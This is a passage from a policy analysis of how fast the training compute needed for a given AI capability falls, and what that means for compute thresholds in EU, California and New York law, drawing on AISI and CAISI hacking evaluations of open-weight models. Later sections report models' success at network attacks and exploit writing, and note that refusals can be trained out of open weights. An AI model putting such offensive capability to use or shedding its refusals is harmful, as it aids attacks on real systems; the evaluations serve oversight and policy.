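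The main weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and saw 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and the European threshold is 50 million times larger. Over that range, small errors in the slopes become very large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slopes without holding any point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Closing most of the gap to 22,000 is therefore weak confirmation, especially as that number is itself an extrapolation.

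The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments used one collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens, and didn't test better data or post-training.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, and Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference in slope between pure Transformers and designs that mixed in LSTM parts in translation.

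### The rate depends on the method it starts from

If gains grow with scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method an analyst compares against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time without changing the design. The efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute increases. But the gain over a dense Transformer, in which all the parameters work on every token, stays at 2 times.

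The estimate of zero growth depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this. It cites one study that estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. That would make the growth rate positive, but still very different from the rate measured against LSTMs.

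For a compute threshold, efficiency gains should be measured from the method that first reached the capability. The models that worried lawmakers in 2023 were already Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't reduce the compute needed to match them. If that switch accounts for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023, the familiar estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for a 2023 capability falls below 10^25 FLOP. Comparisons between recent models are less affected by this problem. For example, both Qwen models that MIRI compared were Transformers.

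### Evidence from small training runs

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-dependent improvements, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs, from compute-independent improvements, which help at any scale. They estimate from published results that the largest efficiency gains are compute-dependent, at 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs. Each compute-independent improvement they reviewed gave less than a twofold gain.

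Their Transformer estimate comes from translation models in the original 2017 work, which took between 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. So the most important compute-dependent advance was already reducing compute by a factor of 20 or more at around a millionth of the European threshold. The 11-fold estimate for mixture-of-experts is less reliable because it compares the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

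Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models of two sizes, making one change at a time, and compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
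| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and rotary encoding encodes each token's position in the text. FlashAttention uses the chip's memory more efficiently, which saves time but not FLOP. The last two methods simplify how a model relates tokens to one another.

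The two methods that Sanderson and colleagues call compute-dependent harmed the smaller model and roughly matched the baseline on the larger one, which fits their theory. But neither beat the baseline at either size, and one of them, multi-query attention, mainly speeds up a finished model. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which would make those changes more useful for small budgets than large ones. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training.

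In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) discusses an earlier version of these results, which he helped produce. He argues that compute-independent gains make thresholds harder to define because significant improvements might happen below the level a regulator expects.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a longer record of progress on a tiny budget. Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and can change almost anything except the training text. The first time listed in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the contest's rules and early records, is 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to just under 3 minutes by late January 2025, to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*), and to 81.2 seconds in May 2026 (djdumpling,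 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The latest claim, in a post collected by Backlist (2026), is 77.34 seconds in June 2026, credited to a project that uses AI to do AI research.

That is a 35-fold reduction in two years, or 5.7-fold a year. Most of it came in the first eight months, partly because the starting point was a plain program that nobody had tuned for speed, so it may not contradict the idea that small budgets gain little. The first new record, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, came from adjusting the learning rate and adding rotary encoding, which was already well known. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the record time fell about 1.9-fold a year, with almost no change in the first half of 2025 and faster progress afterwards. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, which also produced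 a large gain from a simple baseline, cutting the time from 74 minutes to less than one.

The speedrun measures time, not FLOP, and some records came from faster software. But in the first eight months, the text the model needed fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, almost as much as the time did, so most of the early gain was probably a real saving in compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the original run took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP and the early 2025 record about 5 × 10^17.

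Some of the speedrun's methods may work only on small models. The organisers say that methods that impose extra structure on the model are unlikely to scale. When they used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the GPT-2 model of that size for $233 instead of $576, which is about 2.5 times cheaper. At the contest's smaller model size, the record at that time was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline.

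Small runs also use little enough compute that AI systems can search for improvements by trial and error. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours in total, on a version of the contest where they could change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and a few related settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 18 models, is 2,726 steps, or 9% below the human record. So far, the agents have made small gains on a recipe that people had already improved a great deal.

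Andrej Karpathy wrote the program the speedrun descends from. He also wrote nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the cost. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), he says the cost fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, and the remaining factor of 60 works out to about 1.8 a year.

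These small-budget estimates agree fairly well with one another:

| Source | Training compute | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10^16 FLOP | A decade to 2023 | about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 |
| Willison, adjusted for hardware | Not given | 2019 to 2026 | about 1.8 |
| Forethought | 10^18 FLOP | 2017 to 2025 | 1.9 |
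| Speedrun records, in time | Below 10^18 FLOP | February 2025 to June 2026 | about 1.9 |

Forethought's figure comes from an earlier version of the MIT results, and most of it comes from the switch to the Transformer. The same calculation gives about 3.5 times a year if training compute grows as it did historically.

All five are far below the 8.6 times a year on MIRI's most trustworthy line. Scale can't explain the whole difference, because the measures also differ. The small runs were mostly tested on text prediction or easy benchmarks, while MIRI's scores come from finished models that also gained from post-training and sometimes from training aimed at the tests.

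### What this means for a threshold's half-life

Nobody has measured f(C) near 10^25 FLOP, so the consequences for thresholds are an inference. Suppose a capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, and each new method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The first methods then apply to a large run and save a lot, while later ones apply to a run that is already much smaller and save less. The rates below are invented to show the effect.

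| Fall in compute needed | Assumed fall per year | Time for this step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^25 | 10 | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |
| 10^25 to 10^24 | 5 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10^24 to 10^23 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 10^23 to 10^22 | 2 | 3.3 years | 7.8 years |

At a constant 10 times a year, the whole fall would take four years. The slowdown makes no difference to the European threshold in this example, because the compute needed for the capability falls below 10^25 FLOP after one year either way. It would keep a much lower threshold effective for longer, and it would help a regulator worried about Barnett's scenario of a dangerous model trained on a single graphics card. Forethought makes a similar point about a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the limit would hold for longer than the usual rate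 of 3 times a year implies, and there would be less need to restrict research on better methods.

Applying a single half-life to all training budgets can therefore cause errors in both directions. A rate measured on very large models, soon after a capability appears, would underestimate how long the compute needed takes to fall to small budgets. Measuring the rate on small models instead would overestimate how long the European threshold lasts. This may affect Ho and colleagues' estimate, since most of the models behind it took less than 10^22 FLOP to train. A slowdown would be hard to detect with MIRI's method, which fits a straight line through at most eight models at each score.

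Some efficiency gains are larger for small training runs. Forethought cites a study finding that filtering out poor text helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute, which fits Patel and Han's suspicion about large models. Distillation also saves small models a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning may instead help large models more, because a developer can reward successes only if the model sometimes succeeds, but Forethought calls the evidence suggestive at best. If better data and distillation account for most of the recent catch-up, the slowdown in the table could be much weaker or absent.

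For a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the safest choice is a rate of efficiency improvement measured on models whose training compute falls between the amount at which the capability first appeared and the threshold. Whether the rate varies with scale then matters little, because the calculation doesn't extend below the data.

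## Gains after pre-training: post-training and longer reasoning at use

A model whose pre-training compute stays below a threshold can still perform like one above it. Its developer can improve it in post-training with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or software that lets it use tools, and whoever runs it can let it compute for longer on each task. Most post-training techniques add very little to total training compute, and running the model for longer adds nothing.

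Researchers measure these improvements, too, as a compute-equivalent gain, written *g* here. If *g* is 10, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs like an older one that took 10^26. A threshold at T then catches only what once needed *g* × T. The correction to the coverage window has the same form as the one for distillation:

coverage window = ln(F0 / (*g* × T)) / ln *a*

If a technique improves a model as much as 10 times more training compute would, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 1.5 years at *a* = 3, down from 3.6, and for about 6 months at *a* = 20, down from 1.3 years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP stops covering the capability as soon as the technique is available, because a model then needs only 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to reach it.

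The correction applies only if the first model to reach the capability did not use the technique. Reasoning models have set most capability records since late 2024, so for those capabilities F0 already includes the gain from reasoning, and reasoning does not further reduce the compute a follower needs.

A one-time gain also differs from a faster yearly rate. Suppose pre-training efficiency improves 3-fold a year and one new post-training technique adds a factor of 10. Over two years the compute needed falls 90-fold, an average of 9.5-fold a year. Over five years it falls about 2,400-fold, an average of 4.8-fold a year, and once the technique has spread the rate returns to 3. Only a steady supply of new techniques raises the yearly rate *a*. Anthropic once put post-training progress at 3-fold a year, which Epoch AI lists as an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it. If that figure were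 right, the combined rate would be 9 and the half-life would be 3.8 months instead of 7.6.

Applying *g* to a rate that already includes post-training gains counts them twice. Ho and colleagues' figure of about 3 is for pre-training, so it needs to be corrected by *g*, but MIRI's 16 already includes much of the post-training gain.

### Cheap improvements to a finished model

The standard survey of single techniques is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). For each technique, they estimated how much training compute a plain model would need to match a model that used it, and divided that by the second model's training compute. They ran no experiments of their own. Often they could find only a larger plain model that the improved one had beaten, which gives a lower bound on the gain.

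Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times more training compute, so on those questions, learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off compute, as a share of training | Compute per use |
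|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a program that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on the HumanEval coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
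| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and Epoch AI summarises the usual range as 5 to 30. The InstructGPT row shows that a gain on one test may not apply to others. More pre-training is a very poor way to teach a model to follow instructions, so it would take an enormous amount to match the effect of fine-tuning. On many other tests, the same fine-tuning gave no gain.

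Fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the original training compute and sometimes under 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so fine-tuning a model of that size would cost about $5,000 to $500,000. This matters to a regulator because many companies and universities could pay that, and the original developer may not know what others have added to its model.

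Developers combine these techniques, but nobody knows how far the gains add up. In the MIT experiments on pre-training, multiplying separate gains overstated the total, and the same could be true of gains after pre-training. Some techniques work only on models that are already large. Step-by-step prompting helps bigger models more, so a gain measured on a leading model may be smaller for a model trained with far less compute than the threshold.

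Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered hazardous. For compute, this means dividing the threshold by *g*. If a technique gives a tenfold gain, the threshold has to drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP to cover the same capabilities, and it then also covers models to which nobody ever applies the technique.

### Reasoning models

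Reinforcement learning for reasoning has produced a broader gain than most earlier techniques. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the scores of o1, which they took to be its reasoning counterpart. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, with several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

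Ho and Berg used Anthropic's models to roughly split that gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared scores with extended thinking on and off. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of roughly 3 from each. Longer thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long.

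The estimate relies on outsiders' guesses about the pairings and on only a few models for each curve. The tests are also the kind on which reasoning models do best, because a program can check a mathematics answer and reward it. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and guessing where a photograph was taken was among the tasks that barely benefited. For a capability that is hard to check automatically, *g* could be close to 1.

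Early developers achieved these gains with little additional counted compute. Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of the models they studied. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI governance, uses illustrative totals of 1.01 times the pre-training compute for o1 and 1.1 times for its successor, o3. But in July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting it used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4.

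In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that this phase of large gains from little compute is ending. He compares two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of total training compute, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. If Ord is right, further gains from reinforcement learning will mostly show up in the FLOP count, and a law that includes post-training will capture them.

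Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes behind it come from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the horizontal-axis numbers. Reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since, and in one experiment at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Gains of that sort would let more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold each year.

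Companies disclose very little about post-training compute. Ho concluded in February 2026 that there wasn't enough public data to work out a trend, so estimates in this area are of single gains, not yearly rates. GPT-5 is an example of a developer relying more on this poorly disclosed stage. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, it took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

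### Exchanging inference compute for training compute

If a model can make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer, the exchange rate determines how much a threshold misses. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, in which 10 times more inference compute was worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In his essay on reinforcement learning he cites estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. Both fit a simple power law,

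*g* = I^e

where I is the factor by which inference compute rises and e is between about 0.5 and 1. The second estimate gives e = 2/3.

| Training gap to make up | Extra inference at e = 1 | At e = 2/3 | At e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (10^25 to 10^26) | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 100 times (10^24 to 10^26) | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

As an illustration, Ord describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That requires e = 0.75, sustained over the full 10,000-fold increase. This is near the optimistic end, because many techniques stop helping well before that point. For example, asking a model the same question a thousand times and taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model nearly always gets it wrong. Ord notes that pushing back these plateaus has taken substantial research,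 but also that o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time.

### What the 2026 tests found

The best recent evidence on plateaus comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. They added data from two of AISI's hacking tests, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Models could submit again after a failed answer, and the main experiment had two versions, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right.

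Models' scores in hacking, research-level mathematics and command-line work kept rising well past the usual token budgets. AISI's summary of the results, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the narrow hacking tasks were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's performance in such simulations was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

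On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents, reports results that fit this explanation. Success on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, rose with spending per task. On a test of investigating a security breach, extra spending often went to more database searches after the agent had missed the key clue.

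A larger token budget can greatly raise a model's measured ability. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. For the leading models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

Not all of that sevenfold increase is inference substituting for training. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising compute. A model may think longer to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, or it may be doing a longer job that takes more steps. AISI's data contain a lot of the second kind. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens that any model needed rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take. A small token budget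 therefore stops a model partway through a long task, and raising the budget reveals an ability that the model already had from training.

AISI also tested only leading models, and the newer ones gained more from large budgets than the older ones. A model trained below 10^25 FLOP may therefore gain less than these results suggest, unless efficient training has already made it as capable as last year's leading models. No published experiment has run models from both sides of a threshold with budgets chosen to make them perform equally well.

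### Whether cost limits the erosion

Ord argues that longer reasoning undermines compute thresholds only to a limited extent. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, while inference costs recur with every task. If a small model needs a hundred times as much inference to match a large one, a given stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. The small model is then a poor commercial substitute, and its owner can't quickly deploy it across an economy. Ord adds that large models also gain from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. For these reasons, he does not recommend that governments abandon compute thresholds.

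Epoch AI accepts that the cost is real at first but argues that it doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about 3-fold over eight months, or about 5-fold a year. If costs fell 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the pace may slow, since there is probably a size below which a model can't be generally capable. It also warns that benchmarks make small distilled models look more capable than they are.

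Recurring cost matters less to someone planning a single harmful act, as Scher argued, writing for MIRI, with his example of $24 software exploits. If a weaker model could produce one with more inference, then at e = 2/3, making up a tenfold gap in training would raise the cost to about $770, and a hundredfold gap to $24,000. Neither cost would stop a criminal group with a definite target. The calculation assumes that the weaker model doesn't hit a plateau first, which is much less certain than the price.

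Ord largely agrees about this case. He writes that once performance grows with inference, more models will be adequate for someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as getting information for acquiring chemical or biological weapons. The disagreement is mainly about wide use. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost. Multiplying that cost by 32 brings it close to the human cost, although a smaller model's tokens would be cheaper.

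How much the recurring cost of longer reasoning helps depends on the threshold's purpose. Regulators can rely on that cost for a year or two if the law targets broad economic effects, but not much if it targets rare, very harmful acts. For such acts, the threshold depends on the gains levelling off.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 and the AI Act's recital count post-training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold in training compute. None of the three counts the compute a finished model uses to answer users.

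Counting post-training compute matters only when there is a lot of it. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 1% for fine-tuning has a total of 5.05 × 10^24, about half the European threshold, even if the fine-tuning makes it perform like a model with ten times the compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as xAI reportedly did, a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training reaches 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold.

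Changes by outsiders are harder to catch. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over thirty times the compute that the typical technique in the 2023 survey would need.

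The EU can partly address inference in two ways. Ord reports that its Code of Practice for the most advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk, which helps with models the law already covers. The Commission can also designate other models because of their capabilities, a power that Ord says SB 53 does not offer. He also sees a gap in timing, because the AI Act counts the compute a developer uses for long reasoning to produce training data, but in his reading the duties begin only when the model reaches the European market.

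Ord also considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models that have had post-training for long reasoning. The rule would still cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. He concedes that the second threshold would make the rule less clear. The rule would also miss a model that its developer releases without such post-training and someone else improves later, unless the law adds the second party's work to the first party's total.

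## Whether dangerous capabilities get cheaper at the same rate

Legislators justify compute thresholds by pointing to a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. But researchers have measured the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability almost entirely on general benchmarks, which mix mathematics, coding and science questions. The range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites, for example, is for general capability.

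In the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a dangerous ability has its own k, the gain from extra compute, and its own yearly rise in b, the quality of methods and data. For general capability, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 6-fold a year. If extra compute helped hacking twice as much as it helps general capability, the compute needed for hacking would fall only e^(0.297 / 0.336), or about 2.4-fold, a year. If developers instead worked hard on hacking data and b rose 50% faster, it would fall about 14-fold a year.

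### Why the rates could differ

A developer who wants one skill can leave everything else out of the training data. Microsoft's phi-1 learned to write Python with over 200 times less compute than a model that learned many programming languages. Someone could train a small model on exploits this way, or fine-tune a general model on them with little compute. Either way, the dangerous ability would take less compute than a general index of training efficiency suggests.

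Some developers instead remove hazardous material from training. In October 2026, Moonshot took cyber-related data out of the training text and reinforcement-learning exercises for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Filtering therefore doubled the failures, although the model still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. Filtering slows the fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability only if every capable developer does it, because the model that reaches it with the least compute will probably come from a developer who didn't filter.

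Safety training mostly changes what a model will do when asked, and has much less effect on what it can do. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train the refusals away. An analyst who scores a refusing model as incapable will overestimate how much compute the ability requires.

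Tuning to benchmarks biases the comparison the other way, by making general capability seem to need less compute than it does. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) judged it to be about 8 months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the lag looked like 2 months. If small models owe part of their general scores to tuning, their hacking or laboratory skills will be weaker than those scores suggest.

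Long tasks probably also slow the fall in compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right. A model that succeeds 98% of the time at each step finishes about half its attacks. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 90% about 3%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how two models with similar scores on short questions can differ greatly at completing a whole attack.

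### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

The best evidence on a specific danger concerns hacking, and it measures time, not compute. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks could be done by a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of experience.

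AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, giving each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI then found the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. That summary fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, a network simulation, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

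AISI warns that the study doesn't support conclusions about other capabilities. The warning is needed because a model's standing can differ by capability. The American agency CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a February 2026 model in hacking but with a December 2025 model overall.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
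| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Epoch AI's data, by contrast, suggest that open models lag further behind on hacking than they do in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI built only from hacking benchmarks and found GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. On the general index, open models trailed by an average of four months earlier in the year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus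 Research, which timed ten security professionals on hacking tasks and put the open-weight lag at 5.7 months. The best estimates of the hacking lag therefore range from 4 to 7 months, but researchers can't yet say whether it is longer or shorter than the general one.

### A partial score and a working exploit

A single lag also hides large differences between parts of the same ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so open models were improving quickly. But K3 never reached the last stage, running its own code on the target, while the most capable American models reached it on 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests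 that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may be responsible. A model trained this way can learn little about exploits if the other model refuses to write them, but nobody has tested that explanation.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Whether K3 counts as having this ability depends on how reliable a regulator thinks it must be. An attacker with ten attempts and a one in ten chance on each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 cost AISI an estimated $46, so ten runs at a similar price would cost under $500. Failed attempts against a real company might set off alarms, which the simulation doesn't penalise.

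Models may soon be able to complete the last stage. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits before the fixes reached users, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open-weight model can already do something a regulator would worry about, though GLM-5.3 might not pass the test K3 failed, which targeted Chrome and was set up differently.

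Another comparison suggests an even smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. These results are consistent with the larger gaps that the government institutes found, because the models followed multi-step instructions, which is easier than planning an attack alone.

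The leading models can now break into harder targets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. There were no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI says its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

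### From months to compute

If the later model used R times less compute and arrived L months after the earlier one, the lag converts to a yearly rate of R^(12 / L). Neither AISI nor CAISI gives training compute in these evaluations, and Anthropic, whose models appear in most of the hacking comparisons, doesn't publish it. The same lags are therefore compatible with almost any rate:

| Later model's compute | Rate if the lag is 4 months | Rate if the lag is 7 months |
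|---|---|---|
| Same as the earlier model's | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 8 | 3.3 |
| A third | 27 | 6.6 |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 52 |

The upper figures would also include existing differences in skill between companies.

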